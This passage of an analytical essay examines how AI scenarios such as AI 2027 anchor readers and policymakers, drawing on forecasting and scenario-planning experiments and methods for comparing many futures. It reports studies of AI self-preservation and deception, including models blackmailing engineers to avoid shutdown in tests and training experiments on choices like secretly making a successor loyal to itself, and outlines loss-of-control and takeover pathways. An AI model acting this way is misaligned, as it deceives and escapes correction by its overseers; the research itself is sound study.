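One of the questions was whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was considering independence. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' probabilities for the simple outcomes initially added up to 1, as they should. After the experts considered more detailed combinations, such as a separatist election victory followed by a referendum during a recession, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09.

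Such totals are impossible if exactly one outcome will happen. They arise when people judge each branch by how believable it is and lose track of how much probability they have already assigned. Suppose an expert starts with a 20 percent chance that Canada breaks up and an 80 percent chance that it stays together. The exercise then divides each outcome into four branches. Every break-up branch has a plausible plot, so the expert gives each one 12 percent, for a total of 48 percent. The branches in which Canada survives get 27.5 percent each, for a total of 110 percent, which brings the sum to 158 percent.

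The expert could divide every probability by 1.58 to make the total 100 percent again. But the chance of a break-up would then be about 30 percent instead of the original 20, because the exercise inflated the less likely outcome more. Similarly, Collins reports that Tetlock's foxes didn't return to their original forecasts after adjusting their probabilities, and that their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

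The economist Bryan Caplan, discussing the exercise on Econlib (2006), adds that the experts had raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected. Hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the strange hypotheticals. Perhaps specialists did worst because they knew enough to make every branch convincing. If so, the people who write AI scenarios are at particular risk, since most of them know the subject well and are willing to take strange futures seriously.

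Tetlock's experts gave too much weight to too many stories, which is nearly the opposite of anchoring on one. Their mistake also differs from that of the people betting on marbles, who underestimated the chance of at least one success. The bettors judged the whole set of chances at a glance, while the experts had to put a number on each branch and could guess too high each time.

This inflation can make forecasts better or worse, depending on what people would have predicted without it. Canada stayed together, so experts who began to take a break-up more seriously became less accurate. Forecasters of AI have often expected too little progress, so an exercise that pushed them towards unusual outcomes might have improved their forecasts. But the improvement would have been luck, because the exercise raises the probabilities people give to unusual outcomes whether or not those probabilities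 were too low.

The same thing can happen when experts think about the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about ways history could have gone differently. Many could surprise themselves when encouraged to work through a particular "what if". But the more they explored alternative histories, the more likely they were to assign too much probability to too many of them.

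Searching a failure path for intervention points is an exercise of this kind, but on an invented history. Someone who works through ten possible interventions in detail may overestimate how many of them would have prevented the disaster.

### Do scenarios make people more or less confident?

Consultants often recommend scenario planning as a cure for overconfidence. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments that tested how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their forecasts. MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident.

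Schoemaker concluded that scenarios work by setting one bias against another. People tend to consider too narrow a range of futures and, because of the conjunction fallacy, they also find detailed stories more believable than they should. A detailed story about an unfamiliar future can therefore persuade them to consider more possibilities. This is a good reason to show a reassuring executive a story about AI going wrong, but it hardly applies to someone who already thinks about little else, because disasters may be the only futures they consider.

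*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. In their study, psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population five decades ahead. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

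The control group makes this the stronger design, since the MBA students might have widened their ranges only because they were answering a second time. Phadnis and colleagues mention that the results might also disagree because the MBA students were more familiar with their task. If so, scenarios may make people less confident about subjects they know and more confident about subjects they don't. Most people who read about superintelligence probably resemble the undergraduates. But two experiments that differ in several ways can't establish that familiarity explains the disagreement.

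### Sixteen investments and a pile of poker chips

Both experiments used students. Phadnis and colleagues wanted to know how scenarios affect experienced people making real plans, so they ran three workshops for American transport agencies. The agencies chose company owners, transport executives, government planners and others for their knowledge of the region. These participants judged investments such as highways, railway lines and ports over the next thirty years, and they knew that the agency would use their answers.

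A workshop went like this:

1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were.
2. The researchers randomly assigned the expert to one scenario, balancing the types of organisation, and sent a brochure describing it.
3. On the day, experts with the same scenario watched a video about it and discussed what it would mean for the region.
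4. Each of them used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful.
5. They answered the original questions again.
6. After lunch, all the groups met, saw every scenario and compared their votes. Then they answered the questions a third time.

The first workshop, at a state transport department, covered 16 investments. After the experts had seen all the scenarios, 55 percent of their judgements had changed, but the overall pattern of confidence hadn't changed detectably. The second, at an ocean port, covered 15 investments. Nearly 70 percent of the judgements changed, but average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, because some people had become more confident and others less.

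The results are more informative when split by how each investment fared in the scenario. This table covers the judgements at the port that changed after the experts worked with a single scenario.

| Verdict of the group's votes | Changed judgements | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful in the scenario | 62 | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
| Wasteful in the scenario | 70 | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |
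| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |

When experts changed their judgement of an investment, the change was about twice as likely to be favourable if the investment was useful in their scenario as if it was wasteful there. The first workshop gave similar results. At this stage the experts were saying what the agency should do in the real world, not in the scenario, so one randomly assigned, invented future had affected their actual advice.

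The experiment with transport experts is the closest of these to a search for intervention points. An analyst who has read only the path in which a company rushes its safety testing will find testing rules useful and protection against theft irrelevant. If the analyst reacts as the transport experts did, their general support for testing rules will grow and their support for security will shrink. This can happen even if they don't think the story is likely and feel no surer of their advice than before. A warning that the story is improbable might therefore not prevent the effect, and a survey of the analyst's confidence might not detect it.

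The evidence has several weaknesses. The workshops had no control group, so some judgements may have changed just because the experts had spent a morning discussing the region's transport. The experts decided by vote which investments counted as useful and gave their advice soon afterwards, so some may just have wanted to be consistent with their votes. The statistical tests also treated each judgement as independent, although each expert made up to 15. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the experts in each group had favoured its scenario from the start, but it doesn't solve these problems.

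Experts were also less likely to change judgements they were confident in. In both workshops, about 36 percent of the judgements made with the highest level of confidence changed after one scenario. In the first workshop, almost 70 percent of the others did. Part of the gap is an artefact, because someone who is already certain can't register greater certainty. But it suggests that a scenario will most influence people without a settled view, which probably describes most officials who have only recently begun to work on AI.

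At the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between more and less flexible ways of investing in 13 types of infrastructure. Before the exercise, 65 percent of their choices were for the least flexible option, which committed the agency to specific projects. After they had seen several scenarios, that share fell to 50 percent, so the exercise made them more cautious about commitments.

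A single scenario can dominate even when planners have several. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, senior managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios. One of them, "Brave New World", described a deregulated global market and strongly influenced the company's decision in 2001 to buy Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of more than 3,500 shops. The purchase may have been an excellent one. This is only one anecdote, though, and we can't know what the managers would have bought if they had read only the other three scenarios.

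### A second, opposing story

AI 2027 gives its readers two endings, one far more hopeful than the other. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, found that pairing opposite scenarios has side effects, though it seems a sensible protection against anchoring. In two experiments, people forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario would come true. Some saw only that scenario, and others also saw its opposite.

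People who had read both scenarios gave more extreme forecasts, lower for the worst case and higher for the best, and were more confident in them. The second scenario describes another possible world, so it should have made no difference. A forecast of sales during a recession, for example, shouldn't depend on whether the forecaster has also read about a boom. In related work, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal reported in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* that such scenarios can harm demand forecasts and the production decisions that follow.

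If the same thing happens with AI 2027, reading the two endings together will make the "race" ending seem even worse and the "slowdown" ending seem better than it is. Readers may hardly notice that the slowdown puts a small committee in charge, because in the other ending everybody dies.

However, Goodwin and colleagues measured what people expected within a given scenario. They didn't ask which scenario was more likely, or whether a second scenario had made people think of a third. A second ending could therefore make two futures seem more different than they are and still stop readers from treating either one as certain.

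### From seaports to superintelligence

Anchoring could be stronger or weaker with AI scenarios than in these experiments. The transport experts could weigh a one-day exercise against decades of experience with roads and ports. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence, so readers have less to weigh against a story about it. But people who read about AI have usually met other stories, from films to company announcements, and one more may do little to change their views. The experiments also measured people's views almost immediately afterward. Phadnis and colleagues list how long the effect lasts among the open questions, and the answer matters a good deal for laws that take years to pass.

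Scenario writers and readers also face different risks. Carroll's students did the imagining themselves, and Tetlock's experts worked through many branches, so those results apply best to writers. The forecasters in Istanbul and the transport experts reacted to descriptions others had supplied, as readers do. The AI Futures Project's warning is mainly about writers, but the strongest evidence on which measures people favour comes from readers.

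A fairly simple experiment could test readers of AI scenarios directly. Researchers would randomly assign some people to read AI 2027 and others to read the same story with every date seven years later, without telling either group who wrote it. A third group would read nothing. Everyone would then estimate when general AI will arrive. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the first two groups' estimates would show how strongly the dates themselves affect readers.

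To test anchoring in the wider sense, the experiment would also have everyone list the dangers they could think of and divide 100 points among measures such as safety testing, protection against theft and limits on computing power. Only some of these measures would matter in the story. If readers shifted points away from the measures that didn't, while their estimates of the overall danger stayed the same, the scenario would have narrowed their thinking without making them more afraid. Asking the same questions three months later would show whether the effect lasts long enough to influence a policy.

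## How one scenario can dominate public debate and policy

Officials can anchor on a scenario they have never read if colleagues, journalists and lobbyists all discuss AI in terms of it. The scenario's assumptions can then shape their decisions. AI 2027 shows how a scenario can become a common reference, although its fame is much easier to document than its effect on policy.

### From a title to a talking point

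The title AI 2027 is just a subject and a date, so people can repeat it without remembering anything else. The writers' credentials gave people who couldn't judge the technical arguments a reason to listen. Even Marcus, who found the forecast unconvincing, wrote that the authors "have chops". In Reboot's podcast episode about the scenario, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, the host recalled talking to someone who was very attached to the idea that the writers were "superforecasters" and therefore deserved attention.

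The writers then gave several podcast interviews, including one with the columnist Ross Douthat. Marcus began his critique by saying that everybody was talking about the scenario.

Caveats tend to get lost as a story is retold. Suppose 60 percent of the people who pass a story on mention that it is only one possible future, and nobody restores the caveat once it is dropped. After three retellings, only about 22 percent of versions would still include it. Several newspapers, for instance, overlooked the difference between the writers' most likely year and their median. Readers of the original could also miss the writers' statement that they hoped the scenario wouldn't come true, because it was in a footnote inside an information box.

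In the last step, people propose policies in response to the story. For example, an official who picks one of the AI Futures Project's five plans has probably accepted that the race in AI 2027 is the main problem, a view Richard Ngo disputes.

AI 2027's influence on policy is hard to establish. According to Marcus, Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it. If so, the scenario reached the White House, but Vance may have rejected it, or agreed with it and done nothing. A memo or draft law that cites the scenario would be better evidence of influence, as would an official who said that reading it changed their position.

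AI 2027's influence on people who write about AI is much better documented. Taylor Lunt and the independent tracker's author set out to challenge or check it, and researchers have used passages from it to write test questions for AI models. AI 2027 affected which claims these people spent their time on, though they might have studied AI in 2025 and 2026 anyway.

### Whether the year belonged in the title

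Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project, disliked the title *AI 2027*. He thought it would attract attention in the short term but damage credibility once 2027 arrived, including that of other people warning about AI. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect it to make a difference. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if he had.

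The team had used an internal survey to help choose the name. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Looking back, he thought only the third would have been better than the title they used. Even that might not have prevented the confusion, since its proposed web address also contained the year.

One defender of the title "AI 2027" argued that the year would hardly matter. If AI has advanced dramatically by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the writers, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. This is a reasonable argument about the writers' reputation, but a misleading date can also harm other people. A government might rush through bad rules to meet a deadline the writers never set. If 2027 then passes without dramatic advances, officials might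 dismiss later warnings, including those from people who had always expected general AI to take longer.

Other defenders thought a different title would have attracted less attention. The team could easily have tested this before publication by showing randomly chosen people the same summary under different titles, then recording how many read on and when they expected general AI to arrive. If "What Superintelligence Looks Like" had attracted nearly as many readers and left fewer of them expecting general AI in 2027, the year would not have been worth including in the title.

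### How a forecast could help cause a race

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, raised a deeper objection. In a post that Reboot reproduces, she called trying to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. The writers emphasise their forecasting skill and aim for accuracy.
2. They tell a smooth story in which AI advances and spreads through the economy as if nobody had decided that it should.
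3. Readers, especially those who haven't thought much about AI, conclude that this future is more or less inevitable.
4. People who could have changed it don't try, or they prepare for it in ways that make it more likely.

Huang gives a good example of the second step. In the scenario, companies quickly adopt AI that can do people's jobs, but in reality managers have to decide to replace their staff, and they don't do so as soon as research shows it is possible. For the third step, she mentions a friend working in AI safety who found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

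She understates the role of human choice in the story, since its ending depends on a committee's vote on whether to slow down. But she had noticed this vote and found it bleak that a couple of committee members would decide the fate of the universe. Almost no reader will ever sit on such a committee. Her host suggested that the writers could have marked the critical steps in the story and named what a government or company could have done at each one.

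Whether a forecast can change the future depends on who hears it and what they can do. The host observed that predictions about who would become pope had no effect on the result because the people making them had no say in it. Huang contrasted this with venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts money, which then helps the technology win the market.

Game theory shows when a scenario about a race could help cause one. In the earlier example of two companies choosing between full and reduced testing, each got 3 if both tested fully and 1 if both cut testing, while a company that cut alone got 2 and left its rival with 0. Let p be the probability a company gives to its rival testing fully. Testing fully then has an expected payoff of 3p, and cutting has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so testing fully is better if p is above one half. If a famous scenario lowers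 p from 0.6 to 0.4 at both companies, both will cut their testing, and the scenario will seem to have predicted the race correctly.

If a company that cuts alone gets 4 instead of 2, cutting has an expected payoff of 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. That is higher than the 3p it would get from not cutting, whatever the rival does, so the companies will cut their testing with or without the scenario.

Kokotajlo's main defence assumes something like the second case. He told jasmi.news that companies are looking for reasons to do what they already want, and would find another excuse if AI 2027 didn't exist. He told Huang, who recounts the exchange on Reboot, that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to influence the companies much. Huang thought he probably underrated his influence.

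His other defence is that a warning can also prevent what it predicts. He told jasmi.news that staying quiet about the danger would be like noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling nobody in case the driver speeds up. He hoped wider public discussion would get the driver to brake, but admitted that the worry "does keep me up at night a bit".

Huang suggested holding the scenario back until the writers' policy recommendations, Plan A, were ready. That would have given readers something to act on, but Plan A took another fifteen months, and the public would have gone without the scenario's warning during that time.

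Researchers could test part of this disagreement by randomly assigning people to read AI 2027, the same story with intervention points marked, or nothing. Afterwards they could ask participants how much control they think people have over AI and offer everyone the chance to write to a legislator. If readers of the original wrote less often than people who had read nothing, that would support Huang's claim that it discourages the public, and if they wrote more often, it would support Kokotajlo's hope. The experiment couldn't show how a handful of company leaders respond to each other. For that, researchers would need board papers and emails showing what each company expected of its rivals before and after its leaders read the scenario.

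### Investors and hawks

Marcus supports the writers' aim of shaking people out of their passivity about AI, but he thinks the scenario is probably speeding up the race it warns about. He considers it free marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies want investors to believe that general AI is close, and a group of worried outsiders now appears to confirm it. He also thinks such stories make it seem that only today's companies can achieve superintelligence, so governments neglect research into safer kinds of AI.

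Kokotajlo shares some of this concern. He told jasmi.news that he worries about AI companies using the scenario in presentations to investors. He also expects them to cite it when they cut corners on safety, with excuses such as "But China!" Still, he doubts the scenario affects their fundraising or behaviour much, and he thinks the benefits of public awareness are far greater.

The companies' success since then can't settle the argument. OpenAI's valuation rose sharply in the months after publication, but the leading AI companies' revenue was also growing rapidly, which is a more ordinary reason to invest. The presentations would be better evidence. If companies started citing AI 2027 and investors gave it as a reason for paying more, that would support Marcus. If it only replaced another forecast of rapid progress, Kokotajlo's point about excuses would be stronger.

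Marcus also argued that a story about Chinese theft and a lead of only a few months gives hawks in Washington a reason to fund American companies, and that hawks in Beijing can use it to justify funding Chinese ones. He complained that the scenario omits the option of working with China, and proposed an international research project on AI safety instead. The scenario does include a deal between the two countries, but only in 2028 or 2029, after the decision that determines the ending.

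Reboot's host described how such a fear can sustain itself. Once officials assume that a country wants to escalate, they interpret whatever it does as escalation, and their response gives that country a reason to escalate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay raised the fear of an arms race with China before AI 2027 did, but AI 2027 could still have made matters worse. To find out, historians could compare what American and Chinese officials said and spent before and after April 2025, and check whether those who cited the scenario became more hawkish than similar officials who didn't. The writers' own contacts with officials could be misleading, because people who ask for a meeting about a race with China probably already believe in one.

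### Training AI on stories about AI

Jasmine Sun raised another version of the self-fulfilling prophecy with Kokotajlo. Language models learn from huge collections of text, including stories about AI taking over, so a model trained to act as an AI assistant might behave like the AIs in those stories.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on different text. They gave each model thousands of invented situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. One situation came from the passage in AI 2027 in which Agent-4 prepares to build its successor. The model had to choose between making its successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model itself.

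The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The researchers had generated training documents about situations similar to those in the first set of questions, but not to those in the second set, which came from a textbook.

| Training text | First set | Textbook set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
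| Web text plus about 1% stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI affected the models' answers, but good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. After all the models received the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, the model trained on extra bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

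In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. It reported that the bad documents made the model's answers worse on questions close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. More realistic tests, including tasks where the model acted as an agent, showed no consistent difference between versions trained on good and bad examples.

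Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several developers blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic thinks this behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil. This is the company's own explanation, and it is weaker evidence than a comparison between models trained on different text would be.

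None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI 2027. Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 bad documents for each of 2,671 questions, which is far more text than one scenario and the articles about it, so publishing one more story probably has a tiny effect.

Kokotajlo's reply applies however large or small the effect is. He told jasmi.news that if a rocket has raccoons living in its machinery, you should take them out, but you still shouldn't get on. Likewise, companies should remove AI 2027 from their training data, but nobody should trust an AI that would have taken over because it had read the story. He is right that removing the story wouldn't make such a system trustworthy. But companies might deploy it anyway, so his better argument for publishing is that a company this careless would probably meet with disaster for some other reason.

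### The scenario and the stock market

In February 2026 another scenario appeared to have a much faster effect. Citrini Research, a small financial research company, and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a market report from June 2028. *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the plot. AI replaces office workers, who then spend less, and companies respond to the pressure on profits by buying more AI. By 2028, American unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak.

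The scenario appeared on a Sunday. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7 percent, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The Edge Singapore reported larger falls for companies that the scenario mentioned, with DoorDash, American Express and Blackstone down at least 6 percent and Visa, Mastercard and Uber down at least 4 percent. Shah said the reaction was larger than he had expected.

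The text was labelled a "scenario, not a prediction", but it still alarmed people. Kanchwala wrote that its spread had "directly contributed" to the sell-off. Small was more careful in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026), adding that uncertainty about trade policy had played a role. New AI tools were already putting pressure on technology shares, and the investor Nassim Taleb had just warned of bankruptcies among software companies.

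Much of the fall in software shares also came before the scenario. Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* reports that a fund of software shares fell 4.8 percent that Monday, bringing its loss since September to about 35 percent. The fund must have already lost about 32 percent before the scenario could have affected trading.

The larger falls in the named companies' share prices are the best evidence that the scenario mattered. But the writers chose these companies because they seemed vulnerable to AI, so other bad news about AI would also have hit them hard. An analyst could compare them with equally vulnerable companies that the scenario didn't mention. If both groups fell by the same amount, being named made no difference, though the scenario could still have pulled both groups down. The timing is also weak evidence, because American markets were closed when the scenario appeared and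 Monday's opening prices also reflected the rest of the weekend's news.

Even if the scenario caused the whole fall, investors needn't have believed it would happen. If the S&P 500 would be 38 percent lower in the scenario than otherwise, raising the scenario's probability by about 2.6 percentage points would be enough to justify a 1 percent fall. Some traders may not have believed the scenario at all and sold only because they expected others to sell.

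Its effect on public debate is easier to document than its effect on prices. The post, written as a fictional report from 2028, had more than 22 million views on X, and a White House economist dismissed it as "science fiction", according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat's *הדו"ח הוויראלי גרם טלטלה* (2026). Within days the major trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered for Fortune in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

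## How using several scenarios limits anchoring

An official who has anchored on one scenario can choose the wrong measure even if they estimate that scenario's probability correctly. Suppose there are three failure paths, at most one of which can happen, with invented probabilities shown in parentheses. In the testing path (10 percent), an AI company rushes its safety testing. In the theft path (6 percent), thieves steal a model and lose control of it. In the handover path (4 percent), companies gradually hand over their decision-making to AI systems until nobody can take it back.

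All three paths include a step in which an AI gets hold of a large amount of computing power that nobody supervises. The official can choose only one measure. Measure A requires six weeks of testing and halves the risk from the testing path. Measure B requires data centres to check who is using their computers, which cuts the chance of the shared step by 30 percent on every path.

| Path | Risk in percentage points | Saved by A | Saved by B |
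|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Theft | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Handover | 4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 6 |

An official who knows only the testing path compares 5 points with 3 and chooses A, but one who knows all three paths compares 5 with 6 and chooses B.

The official doesn't need precise figures for the other paths. B is better than A as long as they add more than about 6.7 points to the testing path's 10, because 30 percent of 16.7 is 5, the number of points by which A cuts the risk. But it matters which paths include the shared step. If the handover path can happen without unsupervised computing power, B cuts the risk by only 4.8 points and A is slightly better.

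Considering theft also changes the estimate for A, because a model that has to wait five more weeks for its tests spends those weeks on servers that thieves might break into. If theft adds back half of the risk that A prevents, A reduces risk by only 2.5 points, rather than the 5 that an official who never considered theft would expect.

### Branches and grids

The easiest way to get a second scenario is to branch an existing one, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did in AI 2027. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also gave some of its scenarios the same opening and had them diverge at a distinctive event. Branching shows readers where a decision matters, but all the branches share the events before the split. China steals OpenBrain's model in both endings of AI 2027, so comparing them doesn't show what would happen without the theft.

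Writers can also change an earlier assumption. In the AI Futures Project's post on further work, Thomas Larsen asks for versions of Plan A that vary any of its published assumptions. Comparing these versions would show which of the listed assumptions the outcome depends on, but it would not test assumptions that nobody listed.

Planners who want a wider range of scenarios usually start from open questions instead of an existing story. Convergence Analysis calls the subjects of these questions strategic parameters, meaning features of the world that largely determine which measures would work. The economist Anton Korinek used only one parameter, the arrival date of general AI, with three values: business as usual, about twenty years and about five years. Anthropic has also used just one, the difficulty of making AI safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic values.

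In a two-by-two grid, a planner takes two parameters, gives each two values and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations. Convergence Analysis combines Korinek's three values with Anthropic's three to get a grid of nine. A grid can show that the best value of one parameter depends on the other, as in this part of one, with invented scores for how well things turn out:

| | General AI in about 5 years | General AI in about 20 years |
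|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy | 10 | 8 |
| Safety is hard | −10 | 0 |

If both rows are equally likely, waiting twenty years scores 4 on average and waiting five years scores 0, so someone who looked only at dates would want to slow AI down. But if safety is easy, the earlier date is better because people enjoy the benefits sooner. A government that could find out early how hard safety is would have good reason to do so before committing to a long delay.

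### Too many combinations

Grids quickly become unmanageable. Convergence Analysis puts the limit at about four to six parameters, depending on how many values each one has.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield used scenarios to study whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. They had argued on Verfassungsblog that governments need to consider a range of scenarios because experts agree so little about how AI will develop. Four of their parameters had three values each: which input matters most to progress, how fast AI develops, what it can do, and how many companies or states are in the lead. A fifth, with six values, covered whether these are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. Together, the five parameters give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

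Hua and Belfield mostly took the parameters one at a time, which left them with 18 values to examine. This made the work feasible, but it can hide problems that arise only in combination. For example, a competition case can take years. The delay may do little harm if AI develops slowly or if many companies are competing. But if one company is far ahead and AI is developing fast, its lead may become permanent before the case ends.

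Morphological analysis is a way to reduce the number of combinations without giving up on them. It works like this:

1. List the parameters and the possible values of each.
2. Compare the values two at a time and rule out pairs that can't occur together.
3. Discard every combination that contains one of those pairs.
4. Group the remaining combinations by similarity and write a scenario for each group.

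CFG began with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research or whether the leading powers sign a binding safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 combinations of answers. CFG narrowed these mostly by ruling out pairs of answers it judged incompatible. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI can't automate AI research. This removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, because the other seven questions can have any answers.

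A mistake about one pair can therefore leave a possible future out of every scenario. For example, governments might start an arms race because they expect automated research, years before anyone achieves it, but none of CFG's scenarios includes that future.

CFG also left out the possibility that anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. That is reasonable if the aim is to prepare officials for misuse, but an official deciding whether to ban such models will see only futures in which releasing them goes badly.

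### How fifteen million futures became four

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) began with 15,116,544 combinations of 14 parameters. Ten parameters had three possible values and four had four possible values.

Kilian and colleagues asked people who worked on AI, risk and related subjects to rate every value for its likelihood and for its impact on security and stability. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact. Respondents rated each value independently of the others. The researchers then averaged the ratings for two values at a time. General AI had a likelihood of 51 percent and a competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies race to develop it, had 55 percent, so the pair scored 53 percent.

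After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they had 1,120 left. They sorted these with k-means clustering, an algorithm that divides data points into groups so that each point is close to the average of its own group. The user decides how many groups there will be. Kilian and colleagues ended up with four and wrote a scenario for each:

- In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
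- In "Accelerating Change", technology giants dominate and AI changes faster than institutions can manage.
- In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many limited AI systems connect and become hard to control.
- In "Emergence", an arms race leads to a sudden jump in ability outside the West before 2042.

The scenarios differ enough that someone who had read only about a sudden takeover would find at least two unfamiliar dangers among them. But the averaging loses the information that morphological analysis is supposed to preserve. General AI with a competitive takeoff can't be more likely than general AI alone, which scored 51 percent. By the same method, an arms race under strong international governance would score 55 percent, although the two are barely compatible.

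The ratings aren't ordinary probabilities, because the figures for when advanced AI will arrive add up to 151 percent. Respondents gave 42 percent to arrival within 20 years, 66 percent to arrival in 20 to 40 years, and 43 percent to arrival in more than 40 years.

The clustering also arranged the futures roughly from low scores to high ones, with "Balancing Act" at the mild end and "Emergence" at the severe end. This ordering makes it easy to overlook mixed futures, such as a sudden jump in ability under strong governance, in which a government would face a serious problem but have the means to deal with it.

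Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as good at prediction as the expert opinions behind them. Those opinions date from 2022, when respondents rated arrival within 20 years as the least likely of the three options. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s. A planner using the four scenarios today would need to give the early dates much more attention than the respondents did.

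### Mapping the causes

Researchers can also put the causes of many futures into one diagram. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) did this for the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, using software that lets people attach probabilities to parts of the diagram. An arrow from one box to another means that learning about the first should change your estimate of the second, often because one causes the other.

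*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, a post from the project, shows how such a map helps find shared steps. It describes three ways humanity could lose control without any single group or AI taking over. Two come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*: a slow catastrophe in which AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and a sudden one in which many influence-seeking AI systems take power. In the third, AI systems do what their users want, but competition between the users destroys most of what people value.

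| Requirement | Slow catastrophe | Sudden failure | Destructive competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single project dominates the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems are misaligned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Society depends on AI | Probably | Probably | No |
| AI systems seek influence | No | Yes | No |

The last column shows why solving alignment might not be enough to prevent the loss of control, though someone who had read only Christiano could conclude that it would be. Keeping society able to manage without AI would be a good backup to alignment because it would help against the same two failures, but it would not help against destructive competition.

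The first row poses a more awkward problem because the project also considers catastrophes in which a single misaligned project comes to dominate everyone else. A government could reduce that risk by helping more companies catch up with the leader, as Plan A does. But all three failures in the table require that no project dominates, so some of the risk would shift to them. Half of measure A's benefit could disappear this way in the earlier example.

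The post admits that its logic is too binary. It leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which only some AI systems are aligned. Convergence Analysis adds that a map of this kind takes a lot of work and is fragile, because the real dynamics are unlikely to fit a neat diagram. A map also has no dates, so it can show that a regulator should worry about society's dependence on AI, but not whether there is still time to act.

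A simpler version is to write several failure paths in the same format and compare them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the steps from initial hazard to harm for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. An analyst could lay the six paths side by side and mark every step that appears more than once.

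### Searching for the futures in which a measure fails

With a grid or a map, the analyst describes the futures first and then asks how a measure would do in them. In robust decision-making, a method developed at RAND, the analyst starts with the measure. They vary the assumptions widely, search for cases where the measure fails and work out what those cases have in common. Then they revise the measure and search again. The method is meant for deep uncertainty. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes this as a situation where nobody can assign a particular probability distribution.

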